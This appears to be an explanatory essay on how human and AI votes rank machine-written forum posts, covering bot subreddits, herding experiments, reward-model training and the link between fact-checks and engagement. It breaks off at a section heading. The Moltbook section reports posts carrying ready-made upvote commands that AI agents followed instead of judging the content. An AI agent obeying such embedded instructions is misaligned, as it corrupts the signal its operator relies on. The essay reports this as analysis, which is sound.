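# What Human Votes Select for When AI Writes the Discussion

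## Forums where machines write and people only vote

Many online forums let readers rate what other people write. On Reddit, a reader can give any post or comment an upvote or a downvote, and the score is the upvotes minus the downvotes. Posts with high scores tend to appear near the top of the page, where more people see them. In a few forums, programs now do all the writing and people only vote. People also rate AI writing outside forums. On the social network X, they rate fact-checking notes that AI systems write, and chatbot users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons under the answers.

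These systems differ in who writes, who votes, and what the operator does with the votes. Here, language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it) write everything, and people only rate it. The operator then uses the ratings as a selection signal, a measure for deciding which outputs or models to keep, show or copy. Votes are attractive for this because counting them takes almost no time, while checking whether ten thousand posts are true takes expert time. Votes therefore become a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. But people may upvote a post because it is true, funny or lurid, or because it was already at the top with four hundred upvotes when they arrived.

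### r/SubSimulatorGPT2

Forums of this kind are older than modern chatbots. In 2015 a Reddit administrator known as Deimorz set up r/SubredditSimulator, where more than 200 bots each imitated a different subreddit (a topical board on Reddit, marked by "r/"). The bots used Markov chains, which pick each word from those that often followed the previous word in the source text, and most of the results were nonsense. Deimorz described the board as "intended to be watched, not interacted with", and a moderation bot kept people out of the threads, according to The Daily Dot's *Behold the recursive weirdness of a subreddit made entirely of bots* (2015).

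r/SubSimulatorGPT2, which a Reddit user called disumbrationist was running by June 2019, kept the format and swapped in GPT-2, a much more capable language model from the company OpenAI. In the forum's own explainer, *What is this?*, disumbrationist asked people not to post or comment and sent all discussion to a separate board. The explainer has no rule about voting, so Reddit's arrows were the one way left for a visitor to take part.

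To make the bots, disumbrationist downloaded up to about 500,000 comments from each board, tagged where each comment began and which one it answered, and continued GPT-2's training on each board's file, a step called fine-tuning. To build a thread, the software picked a board at random and generated an opening post with that board's model. It then prompted the same model, or other boards' models, with that post to generate comments and replies. A new thread went up every 20 to 30 minutes. Diwan, Chakravorty and Shafiq (2021), in *Fingerprinting Fine-tuned Language Models in the Wild*, gathered 401,214 comments that 108 of these bots posted between June 2019 and January 2020. They found the text fairly coherent and close to the source boards in comment length and vocabulary.

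Researchers and journalists have documented the bots in far more detail than the votes, so it is hard to establish which posts rose to the top of r/SubSimulatorGPT2. The nearest evidence is a "top post" from the older forum, quoted by the Daily Dot, in which a bot imitating r/MensRights went from disgust to "how great apartheid was" to a garbled claim about population decline. A journalist picked this single post for effect, but it's hard to see what readers could have been rewarding except its absurdity. A related bot, which parodied the posting history of any user who summoned it, collected nearly 74,000 upvotes within a few weeks, and its appeal was also the imitation.

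GPT-2 improved the bots' grammar but not their accuracy. According to gotcha!'s *There's a subreddit populated entirely by AI personifications of other subreddits*, one bot credited *The Godfather* with a famous line about a KFC worker who plans to bomb the Soviet Union, and another linked to a newspaper story that did not exist. People visit the forum for entertainment, so a mistake like the first may well earn upvotes. An operator can use the scores to learn something about what amuses Reddit users, but the scores would be a poor guide to which bot to trust with a question.

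The forum did not stay busy. Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, found that Reddit's GPT-2 communities were most active around 2020 and 2021 and had largely dissolved by 2024. The only simulated forum that had grown was r/SubSimGPT2Interactive, where people post alongside the bots. *The Imperial Haiku Commission Approves This Message* (Whelan-Shamy and Carlon, 2023) describes how its moderators require bots to be verified and remove hateful ones. In 2020 the moderators banned a bot trained on boards that included r/The_Donald and r/Incels, so votes alone did not decide which bots survived there.

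### Moltbook, where the voters are machines too

Moltbook, a Reddit-like site that opened on 27 January 2026, resembles a larger version of the same experiment, except that AI agents cast the votes as well as write the posts. These agents are language models connected to tools that let them browse the web, run programs and post without a person typing each step. People mostly watch, so the site's scores are not evidence of human taste.

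A huge score on these forums can mean little. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 44,411 posts that agents published before 1 February. The ten most upvoted had about 1.33 million upvotes in total. Nearly a quarter of those (316,857) went to a single post, "A Message from Shellraiser", about six times as many as the tenth-placed post received. Only 12,684 agents had written a post or founded a board by that date, so the top post had roughly 25 upvotes for each of them. The totals don't show whether most of the voters were registered accounts that never posted or some accounts voted more than once.

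Most of the ten posts proclaimed a ruler for the site or promoted a cryptocurrency. Seven of them were also among the ten most downvoted. That overlap is about what visibility alone would produce, because a post that hundreds of thousands of accounts see will collect more upvotes and more downvotes. Jiang and colleagues read it as a sign that the most visible posts were the most polarizing, which is doubtful because downvotes made up less than 1% of the votes on each of the seven. The Shellraiser post, for example, had 1,294 downvotes, about 0.4% of its votes.

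Some posts also tried to influence the voters directly. One agent complained that a poster calling itself KingMolt was demanding upvotes as "loyalty pledges". Another post contained an open apology for tricking agents into upvoting it. Among posts that Jiang and colleagues classed as manipulative, typical terms included "upvote" and "this_post_id", which suggests that some contained ready-made voting commands. Developers build agents to follow written instructions, so an agent that is supposed to judge a post may instead follow the instructions in it.

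People also influenced the content, though it's unclear how much. Agents have human owners, who set them up and can tell them what to post. A computational biologist signed one token launch in the sample and described it as an experiment in "agent-human collaboration", and the author of one heavily downvoted post claimed to be a human who had "hacked" in. Some owners had coins to sell, which gave them an obvious motive to request a viral post. These facts don't show how many of the leading posts people prompted, and upvote totals don't show who had the idea for a post.

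### What changes when no author is human

The most obvious change is the amount of writing. r/SubSimulatorGPT2 was one person's hobby and ran on a model that was small even by the next year's standards, yet its bots produced more than 1,600 comments a day. On Moltbook, Jiang and colleagues found that a single agent had published 4,535 near-identical posts, about a tenth of all the posts in their data, at intervals of under ten seconds. Human attention doesn't grow to match. If the number of posts rises tenfold and the number of voters stays the same, each post gets a tenth of the votes on average, and most get none. The outcome then depends more on which posts the site displays.

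A human author also has something to lose. A doctor who posts bad medical advice under a known name risks embarrassment or worse, and regular readers learn whom to believe. A bot account has no expertise behind it and feels no embarrassment, and its operator can replace it in minutes. Reddit users have tried to build a substitute by replying "good bot" or "bad bot" to automated accounts, and public websites tally these replies. Sun and colleagues used the tallies to identify 3,389 bots, but they warn that covert bots with bad ratings may delete their accounts before gathering even ten votes. The surviving record therefore flatters the population. (The company or person running a bot can have a reputation, of course, if readers know who that is.)

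The most important change for what follows is that an operator can retrain the writer on the votes. Human authors also learn what gets upvotes, sometimes to the detriment of their writing, but they have other aims and learn from only a few dozen of their own posts. A model can learn from the votes on every post at once, and its operator can train it for votes alone. The procedure disumbrationist published did not do this. The models learned from text that people had written, and votes affected only the order of that text in the training files, which mimicked Reddit's "sort by top". The larger version of GPT-2 that replaced the original models in January 2020 also learned from the human boards.

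### What goes into a score

Suppose $V$ people see a post. Its appeal, $a$, is how much readers like it when they judge it alone, without seeing other people's votes; here that means the share who would upvote it minus the share who would downvote it. Herding, $h$, is the change in that margin when readers do see earlier votes. And some of the result, $e$, is chance: who happened to be online that hour, and who could be bothered to click. The score $S$ is then roughly

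$$S = V(a + h) + e$$

The exposure effect, which works through $V$, is the extra votes a post receives because the site displays it higher or longer, regardless of its content.

These factors can easily outweigh appeal. Suppose there is no herding, and 6 in 100 readers would upvote a post while 2 in 100 would downvote it, so that $a$ is 0.04. After 100 views, the post's expected score is 4, with a standard deviation of about 2.8, so it could easily end up with a score of 1 or 7. Now suppose a slightly weaker post, with 5 upvotes and 2 downvotes per 100 readers, spends the day at the top of the page and gets 1,000 views. Its expected score is 30, so comparing total scores would favor the post that readers like less.

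In practice, $V$ and $h$ both depend partly on the score so far, because an early upvote can change how later readers vote and can move the post to where more of them see it. A little luck in the first hour can therefore lead to a large difference in score that looks like a difference in quality.

The equation has no term for accuracy, meaning whether the post's factual claims are true. Accuracy can affect the score only through how people vote, mainly through $a$, and only if enough readers notice an error and mind it. Sensationalism, which is vivid, emotional or exaggerated presentation, can also affect $a$, whether the claims are true or false. An operator who removed all effects of herding, exposure and chance would therefore still be measuring appeal. How closely appeal tracks accuracy is likely to differ between a joke forum and a board where electricians rate wiring advice.

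### Ranking, choosing and training

How much this matters depends on what the operator does with the votes. The mildest use is ranking posts by score. A bad ranking wastes readers' time and hides good posts, but the posts still exist, and later voters can sometimes correct the order.

Choosing leaves less room for correction, because the operator keeps the outputs or models with the best ratings and drops the rest, which then receive no more votes. For example, disumbrationist picked some of the boards for r/SubSimulatorGPT2 to imitate because their bots were "highly rated" on the older r/SubredditSimulator, so ratings of one generation of bots influenced which bots were included in the next. This is harmless in a hobby project, but a company that chose between two versions of an assistant in the same way would be assuming that the version people liked more was also the better one.

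Human votes have the widest influence when they are used in training, because a limited number of them can then shape millions of answers that no person ever voted on. People can't rate nearly enough text to guide a large model directly, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, on examples that people have already rated, until it can predict how people would rate new text. The main model then writes many answers, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the main model to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. This loop is called reinforcement learning.

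A reward model learns whatever regularities the votes contain. Luck mostly averages out over enough posts because it favours no particular kind of text, but a steady exposure effect remains. If short posts with alarming titles usually got the best spot on the page, they'd get more upvotes for that reason alone, and a reward model trained on raw scores would predict high ratings for them. The operator can't separate votes due to placement from votes due to liking without a record of how many people saw each post and in what position.

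## How early votes and display order change the final score

Suppose a board sorts posts by score, and a reader upvotes a new post a minute after it goes up. Its score of 1 puts it above every post that still has 0, so more people see it and some of them vote. Since most votes on sites like Reddit are upvotes, the score probably rises and the post climbs again. Exposure alone can keep this loop going, and herding adds to it if seeing the "1" makes readers vote more favorably.

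### A model in which luck picks the winner

A simple mathematical model called Pólya's urn illustrates how much early votes could influence later ones. Two equally appealing posts, A and B, start with one vote each. Each new voter picks one of them, with a probability equal to that post's share of the votes so far. The first voter is equally likely to pick either. If that voter picks A, then A has two of the three votes, so the second voter picks A with probability 2/3. If the second voter also picks A, the third picks it with probability 3/4.

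What is the chance that A gets exactly $k$ of the first $n$ new votes? Every order in which that can happen is equally likely. The probabilities along the way always have the denominators $2, 3, \dots, n+1$, and their numerators are always $1, 2, \dots, k$ for A's votes and $1, 2, \dots, n-k$ for B's. Multiplying by the number of possible orders gives

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\,\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!} = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

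The answer doesn't depend on $k$, so after 1,000 new votes, A is as likely to have won 10 of them as 500. In the long run, A's share of the votes is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so there is a one in five chance that one of two identical posts ends up with more than 90% of the votes. Within a single run the share settles down, so someone who saw a stable split of 85 to 15 would naturally conclude that readers preferred the first post.

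If A gets one extra vote at the start, it leads by 2 to 1 and its expected share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The expected share stays there because, in this model, the expected share after the next vote always equals the current share. A then finishes ahead of B three times out of four. If both posts already have 100 votes, the same extra vote raises A's expected share only to 101/201, or about 50.2%.

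The more appealing post eventually pulls ahead, but this can take many votes. Suppose A is slightly more appealing, so that 52.4% of voters choose it when the two posts are tied (odds of 1.1 to 1). As before, the votes so far multiply those odds. A will eventually get nearly all the votes, but after 1,000 votes B is still ahead about one time in three. If the same voters had chosen without seeing any votes, B would be ahead only about one time in fifteen.

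### Why real sites show weaker effects

Real voters look at the post as well as the score. Suppose half of them copy the current shares, as above, and the other half ignore the votes and choose by taste, which amounts to a coin flip when the posts are equally good. A's expected share, which starts at 67% because of its extra vote, then falls to under 52% after 300 more votes and continues toward 50%. In the model, any fixed fraction of independent voters moves the expected share toward 50%, but a small fraction takes much longer.

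Sites differ from the urn in other ways too. A reader can upvote both posts or neither, and can downvote. Front pages usually push old posts down to make room for new ones, which stops a lucky post from growing forever. (This also shortens the time in which later voters could correct a bad start.)

Even in theory, later ratings don't always correct the effect of early ones. In *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025) model sites that display an average rating. They assume that the weight a reader puts on this average depends on both the average and the reader's own opinion. Ratings of the same item can then settle at more than one level, depending on how they started. The few earlier studies, they note, suggested that the average would correct itself given enough users. The best evidence on how often early ratings change the final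 level comes from experiments that rerun the same contest several times or cast votes at random.

### The same songs in eight separate markets

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The site randomly assigned each person in this second group to one of eight "worlds" with separate counts, all starting at zero, so the same songs competed eight times. The study measured each song's appeal by its share of downloads among people who saw no counts.

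The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the site arranged the songs in a grid in random order, so a high download count didn't give a song a better position. The second time, it listed them in one column with the most downloaded at the top, so people could be influenced by a song's position as well as its count. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently, and a song's share of downloads also varied more from one world to another. Both effects were larger with the ranked list.

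Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. So a song's rank in any one world was decent evidence about whether it was among the very best or very worst, but weak evidence about much else.

Two later analyses suggest that downloads slowly moved closer to the songs' appeal. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) split each world's downloads into earlier and later halves, using a method that van de Rijt had applied to the same data in 2022. They compared each half with the songs' appeal using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation rose from 0.633 to 0.773 with the random grid, and from 0.575 to 0.660 with the ranked list. The correlation rose in 15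 of the 16 worlds. This looks more like the model with some independent voters than like the pure urn, but the ranked worlds started further from the songs' appeal and recovered less.

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, showed 12,207 people download counts that reversed the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021), in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, report that the very best songs recovered in the long run, but that the false counts led to fewer downloads overall.

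Epstein and colleagues describe a reanalysis by Krumme and colleagues in which the counts affected which songs people tried but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. This suggests that popularity influenced attention much more than opinion. Epstein and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hogg and Lerman in which an item's position had about twice the effect of social influence, and one by Antenore and colleagues that found no social influence at all. The Antenore experiment used only 10 songs in a supervised laboratory, so participants had time to try everything and little reason to consult the crowd. Readers of a busy bot forum can't read everything, so they probably depend on scores and positions more than the music listeners did.

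### Casting single votes at random

In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested how a single early vote affects a comment's score. For five months, they randomly gave new comments on an unnamed news site a fake upvote, a fake downvote or no vote. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. The first person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to see an untreated comment. This increase is relative, so if 5 in 100 first viewers would have upvoted an untreated comment, between 6 and 7 would upvote one with a fake upvote. By the end of the study, comments with fake upvotes had average ratings 25% higher than untreated ones. Readers didn't downvote them more than usual, according to passages of the paper quoted in the forum post *Meta*, so extra downvotes didn't offset the early gain.

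The site did not sort comments by popularity, so a fake vote couldn't move a comment up the page. The 25% effect is therefore mostly herding, without the added exposure that a ranked page would give. A visible vote might change people's opinions, or it might just attract people who were already inclined to upvote. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that the team found little sign that it attracted such people. The fake votes increased voting overall, but they also changed the proportion of upvotes within the same groups of users, so changed opinions explain at least a significant part of the result.

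Fake downvotes had almost no lasting effect. They led some people to downvote the comment too, but others upvoted it, apparently because they thought it had been treated unfairly, and the two reactions roughly cancelled out. UPI (2013) reported that even the first viewer was more likely to upvote a comment with a fake downvote than one with no fake vote. Duncan Watts, one of the researchers behind the music market, suggested to MIT News that the asymmetry would be easier to explain if the site's users tended to be positive in general.

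Herding also depended on the topic. The team found it for comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but did not detect it for economics, IT, general news or "fun". These results don't clearly separate matters of opinion from matters of fact, since herding appeared for business but not for economics, and it may have gone undetected in topics with fewer comments. If the result for "fun" carries over to joke forums such as r/SubSimulatorGPT2, their votes may contain less herding than those on a political board.

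### Reddit, where votes also move posts

In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran two similar experiments on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, one program took the newest post on the site and upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone, with a delay of up to an hour. Another program did the same for the newest comment under a fast-rising post. The programs recorded the scores four days later, and the researchers subtracted the programs' votes.

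Among 93,019 posts, a random upvote raised the average final score by 11.02% and a random downvote lowered it by 5.15%. These averages don't describe most posts. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015), an earlier report on the same posts, found that the upvote left the median score at 2, while the downvote cut it from 2 to 1. The gain from upvotes came mainly from the few posts that became very popular. An upvoted post was 24.6% more likely than an untreated one to reach a score of 2,000. The researchers also estimated, without measuring it directly, that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view. With so few voters, one extra vote is a large part of the early evidence about a post.

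The researchers were surprised that an upvote delayed by an hour had about the same effect on posts as an immediate one. The urn model may explain this, because in it a vote's effect depends on how many votes came before, not on how much time has passed. If half of all posts never get beyond a score of 2, many of them probably had no other votes after an hour.

The results for comments differed from those for posts. A random upvote had no significant effect on a comment's average score, but a random downvote lowered it by 37.4% and made a score of 2,000 or more 46.6% less likely. These figures are less reliable than those for posts, partly because a few enormous scores dominate the averages and most comments get no votes at all. The three groups also should have been about equal in size, but the final data contain 35,704 upvoted comments, 31,830 downvoted ones and 28,952 untreated ones, a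 gap too large to plausibly be due to chance. The paper's introduction mentions 128,316 comments, about 32,000 more than the table of results, so comments may have dropped out of the groups at different rates. If so, the groups may have differed in more than the random vote.

### Why the downvote results differ

Muchnik and colleagues found that readers corrected the effect of a false downvote, while Glenski and Weninger found that the effect lasted. The most likely reason is that the two sites displayed comments differently. On the site Muchnik and colleagues studied, a downvoted comment stayed where it was, so people who disagreed with the downvote still saw it. Reddit, which Glenski and Weninger studied, moved downvoted comments below others and by default showed only the top 200 in a thread. In a long discussion, one early downvote could therefore hide a comment from the readers who would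 have corrected its score.

The first site also let users mark each other as friends, and Watts attributed some of the corrections to friends stepping in. Reddit users mostly interact with strangers. Glenski and Weninger found that more than 99.9% of comments answered someone the commenter had never replied to before.

This explanation fits what is known, but none of these studies tested it by changing only the ranking rule on one site. It also fits the comments better than the posts, since the 200-comment limit doesn't apply to posts. An operator's rule for displaying posts can determine whether voters get a chance to correct an early mistake.

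A newer experiment suggests that extra exposure doesn't always lead to extra votes. In 2022, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues randomly gave one or two upvotes to new questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. The final data in their paper, *Good Question!* (2026), cover 22,856 questions. After four weeks, the upvoted questions had about 12 more views than the untreated ones, which averaged 75, and were 8.9 percentage points more likely to have received an answer. But the researchers detected no additional upvotes from other users.

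That result conflicts with the earlier experiments less than it seems to. Untreated questions gained an average of 0.07 net votes over the four weeks, from roughly 65 views. At that rate, 12 more views would add about 0.01 votes, too few for this experiment to detect. Even a 25% herding effect would add less than 0.02 votes per question, which is about the smallest effect the data can rule out. (In another table in the paper, the upvoted questions are about 0.2 votes ahead, which is hard to reconcile with the main result.) The safest reading is that a vote can quickly bring a post more viewers, and that whether the score also rises depends on how readily those viewers vote.

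### How much information survives

*GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) used an online game to test how much Reddit scores reflect appeal rather than luck and placement. Players saw two images from the same board, with their titles but without their scores, and said which they preferred. They also guessed which had scored higher, a question included mainly to keep the game fun. The game chose the pairs, so popular images couldn't attract extra raters. It collected 20,674 judgments on 400 pairs, or about 50 per pair, and the researchers treated the majority's choice as the true preference.

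The majority preferred the image with the higher Reddit score in 68% of pairs, give or take about 5 points, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When one image came from the top 5% of its board and the other from the bottom half, the figure was almost 90%. Among images that had all done well, score differences were a poor guide to which one the majority preferred. The music market showed a similar pattern, in which only the extremes were informative.

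Herding and exposure don't explain all of the other 32%. Players were divided on many pairs, and only about a tenth of pairs had an agreement score above 0.40, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When readers are split almost evenly, even a fair vote will often pick a different winner than a panel of 50 would. The Reddit score's accuracy rose from about 60% to about 75% as agreement among players increased. A single player's preference matched the Reddit ranking only 54% of the time, so people's tastes vary a lot even for pictures of cats and landscapes.

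The sample also limits how widely the 68% figure applies. The researchers left out pairs in which both images had low scores, because testers found them too hard. They also had few pairs with very large score gaps, so the 90% figure is less certain. Many players came from a board about web games and judged images months or years after Reddit users had voted on them. Scores matched preferences better on smaller boards, perhaps because fewer posts get buried there, but the comparison covers only eight boards.

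Glenski and colleagues discuss earlier work by Stoddard, who instead concluded that Reddit scores reflect quality fairly well once a post has a few votes. But he used a statistical model to infer quality from the votes themselves, and had no separate judgments to check it against. The game provides such judgments, so its result is more convincing, at least for images.

None of these experiments checked whether anything was true. They measured downloads, votes and preferences, so an operator can learn from them at most how well a score tracks what people like. Humans made all the songs, comments, questions and images that people judged.

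### AI-made content and AI voters

The one close test with AI-made content used pictures. In 2020, Epstein and colleagues let visitors vote for "ganimals", hybrid animals generated by an image model, by clicking to feed them. They copied the music market's design, with 16 separate worlds. In half of them, visitors could see how many votes each animal had, and animals with more votes appeared larger. The list layout put popular animals at the top whether or not votes were visible, so the comparison there isolates the effect of counts and sizes from that of order.

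Visible votes made the distribution of votes more unequal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items have equal votes and approaches 1 when a single item has them all, rose by about 0.08 from a baseline of 0.62. An animal's vote share also varied more between worlds, with the average gap rising from about 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points. In worlds without visible votes, people mostly stuck to animals with faces, but in several worlds with visible votes they came to favor underwater creatures without eyes, noses or heads. An operator who had seen only one of the latter worlds might have concluded that people like faceless sea creatures.

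The study was small, with 549 voters and 2,370 votes, because it attracted fewer visitors than planned. The researchers also changed their measure of unpredictability after the fact. Still, the results agree with those from the music market, and there's no obvious reason why voters would stop following each other because a machine made the picture. No experiment yet seems to have had people vote on AI-written posts with some of the early votes assigned at random.

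Replacing the human voters with language models changes the results considerably. Hashemi and colleagues repeated the music market with 168,480 simulated participants, based on 13 models, who read the lyrics of 48 AI-generated songs. Each picked four titles and then decided which of those songs to recommend. Seeing earlier recommendations moved the models' choices away from their independent judgments, on average, nine times as far as it had moved people's with the random order, and four times as far with the ranked list. The models also failed to correct themselves reliably. The more capable models followed earlier recommendations less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. The comparison is rough because people had listened to different songs and downloaded them.

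In another simulation, the models didn't herd. *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a test in which 12 simulated readers voted in turn on a comment about extending library hours during exams. The comment started at −1, 0 or +1, and every reader upvoted it regardless, giving final scores of 11, 12 and 13. The model correctly predicted that an early upvote would attract more upvotes from people, but its own votes didn't follow that pattern. The two simulations may have differed because the first made the models choose among 48 competing songs, while the second only asked whether they approved of a fairly agreeable comment. Either way, an operator can't use simulated readers to work out how much of a human score is due to herding.

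## Whether voters reward sensational or false posts by human authors

Studies that did check facts seem to contradict each other, but they measured quite different things. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) found that false news spread further than true news on Twitter (now X). *Engagement with fact-checked posts on Reddit* (Bond and Garrett, 2023) found that posts with a "true" verdict scored nearly twice as high as posts with a "false" one. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) found that, on all seven platforms it compared, people got more likes and reshares when they linked to low-quality news.

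| | Vosoughi and colleagues | Bond and Garrett | Mosleh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | About 126,000 chains of retweets, 2006–2017 | 10,785 Reddit threads, 2016–2018 | 10,966,502 posts on seven platforms, mostly from January 2024 |
| Outcome | Retweets | Upvotes minus downvotes, and comments | Likes plus reshares |
| Test of truth or quality | Verdicts of six fact-checking organizations | The verdict of a fact-check that a user linked in a reply | Expert ratings of the website behind the link |
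| Main selection problem | Covers only claims that someone thought worth checking | Popular posts may attract more fact-checks | Only people who link to both good and bad sources affect the result |

### Retweets, and the choice of claims to check

Vosoughi and colleagues found tweets that people had answered with a link to a fact-checking site, then traced how those tweets were retweeted. Retweet chains that began with a true claim rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false ones routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. Falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted, even after the researchers adjusted for the author's followers, activity, account age and verified status. Bots sped up true and false news about equally, so they don't explain the difference.

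The researchers suspected that people retweeted false rumors because they were novel. They compared the rumors with tweets that a sample of users had seen in the previous 60 days, and the false rumors were less similar to those tweets than the true ones were. Replies to false rumors also expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones expressed more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. It is plausible that novelty caused the retweets, since someone who makes up a story isn't limited to what happened, but this evidence doesn't prove it.

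Retweeting can turn a small difference in appeal into a large difference in reach. If each tweet in a chain leads to 0.8 further retweets on average, the chain averages five tweets. If each leads to 0.9, it averages ten. In a 2021 analysis quoted in *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022), Juul and Ugander concluded that true and false news spread by similar mechanisms and differed mainly in "basic infectiousness". On that view, false news can spread in long chains without readers liking it far more than true news.

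Totals for a whole claim may also differ from totals for one chain. True rumors were more likely than false ones to have more than 1,000 separate starting tweets. Vosoughi and colleagues also mention an earlier study by Friggeri and colleagues of about 4,000 Facebook rumors, in which true rumors had more shares per rumor.

The main weakness is the choice of claims. The "true" group consisted of claims that had seemed doubtful or important enough to fact-check, which left out most ordinary true statements. As a check, three students judged another 13,240 chains that no fact-checking organization had examined, and the results were nearly identical. The way the organizations chose claims is therefore unlikely to have produced the result. But a rumor-detection program had selected the candidates for this check, so ordinary true statements were still mostly missing.

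Choosing posts differently can reverse the result. *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2022) analyzed 15,256 tweets that volunteers had labeled in Birdwatch, the pilot version of the fact-checking program now called Community Notes. The misleading tweets got about 37% fewer retweets than the others, after similar adjustments for the author. Volunteers had labeled only 872 of the tweets "not misleading", and the tweets they chose to defend were probably already prominent. Authors in this sample had about 40 times as many followers as those in the earlier sample, and about half had verified accounts, compared with 2%.

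The labels are also less reliable than professional verdicts. When Drolsbach and Pröllochs showed 300 of the tweets and their notes to seven people, the panel at least somewhat agreed with 73% of the labels. Neither Twitter sample is random, so we can't use them to estimate how the average false tweet performs.

Readers also respond very differently to different kinds of false posts. In the Birdwatch data, satire and manipulated images or videos got more retweets, while factual errors got fewer. *The Role of Influencers and Echo Chambers* (2025), a study of vaccine posts on a Taiwanese forum, found almost the same average number of reposts for true information (2.39) and misinformation (2.33). But posts that the researchers classed as propaganda had about twice the repost rate of true posts, and posts they classed as disinformation had about half the rate of true posts.

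### Upvotes, and the effect of a visible correction

Votes may follow accuracy better than retweets do. A person can retweet a ridiculous claim to mock it, and the retweet still counts toward its spread. On Reddit, the same person can downvote the post and lower its score. An upvote is also anonymous, so it does less to show friends which side the voter is on.

The Reddit averages fit that expectation. Bond and Garrett studied posts that linked to an outside website, and labeled each post with the verdict of a fact-check that someone had linked in a direct reply. Posts labeled "true" had an average score of about 3,510, compared with about 1,770 for those labeled "false". They also drew more comments, with an average of 930 against 582.

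However, the difference mostly disappeared where no one had posted a fact-check. In another 18,073 threads that linked to the same stories but had no such reply, true posts averaged 61 comments and false ones 87, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both had about 22 separate commenters. These figures are for comments, and the pattern for scores may differ, but they give little sign that readers were noticing the falsehoods on their own.

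Perhaps the fact-checks turned readers against the false posts. Comments on a false post sped up until the first fact-check appeared, when they were arriving about as quickly as comments on true posts. They then dropped off more quickly than comments on true posts. Reddit doesn't make the timing of votes easily available, so the researchers couldn't see whether votes followed the same pattern. Any early difference in votes could also have grown through herding.

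Popularity could instead have led to the fact-checks. People have reason to correct a false post even in a small thread, but less reason to confirm a true one unless many people are reading or arguing about it. The median time to the first fact-check was 117 minutes for true posts and 64 minutes for false ones. If true posts needed a bigger audience before anyone checked them, the true posts in the sample would be mostly popular ones, whatever voters thought of accuracy. This explanation seems at least as likely as the first, and both could be partly right.

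Community rules may also matter. Many Reddit boards require civil, on-topic discussion, and moderators can remove posts that break the rules. But Bond and Garrett found similar removal rates for true and false posts when they counted moderators' removals and authors' own deletions together, so removal probably doesn't explain the result. Boards also differ in what people post. About 62% of the r/conspiracy threads in the data had a "false" verdict. If true stories appeared more often on boards with larger audiences, they would have a higher average score even if every board's voters ignored accuracy.

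The difference between sharing and voting also can't explain all the findings. According to *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023), tweets that volunteers had labeled misleading got fewer likes as well as fewer retweets. Likes and reshares also moved together in the study of seven platforms, but there the lower-quality posts got more of both.

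### Comparing posts by the same person

Mosleh and colleagues avoided the problem of choosing claims by including every post they could find that linked to a rated news site. The ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, combined the opinions of fact-checkers, journalists and academics. This gave them a much more representative sample of news links, but a cruder measure, because a site's rating doesn't establish whether a particular article is accurate.

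They then compared each person's posts only with that person's other posts. Links to the lowest-quality sites got about 7% more likes and reshares than the same person's links to the highest-quality sites. Comparing posts by different people can give the opposite answer. Suppose Ann, who has many followers, averages 100 likes for links to good sources and 107 for links to bad ones, while Ben, who has few, averages 1 and 1.07. If 90 of Ann's 100 posts link to good sources and 90 of Ben's 100 link to bad ones, links to good sources average about 90 likes and links to bad sources about 12, even though each person gets 7% more likes for bad sources.

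In the real data, high-quality news received far more engagement in total because people posted much more of it. Comparing posts by the same user is a better guide for an operator who wants to know what a given audience would prefer. But people who always link to sources of similar quality have almost no influence on that estimate, and those who post both Reuters and Infowars may have unusual followers.

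Ranking algorithms can't be the whole cause, because the association was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order. Reshares still spread a Mastodon post to more people, so exposure still has some effect. On X, the only one of the seven platforms with data on views, lower-quality links did get more views, but that association was only a fifth as strong as the one with likes and reshares. So the people who saw those posts were probably also more willing to react to them.

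It is less clear that low quality attracted them. The gap seemed to come more from weak results for a few well-known outlets, including *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*, than from unusually strong results for low-quality sites. Paywalls didn't explain it. Perhaps followers had already seen the big outlets' stories elsewhere, which would fit the novelty explanation for Twitter, but Mosleh and colleagues didn't test this.

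These studies don't support a general rule that people reward falsehood or that they punish it. Of the three main comparisons, the one within users is the most relevant to a fixed group of voters, and it found a fairly small advantage for low-quality sources.

### Emotional wording in true and false posts

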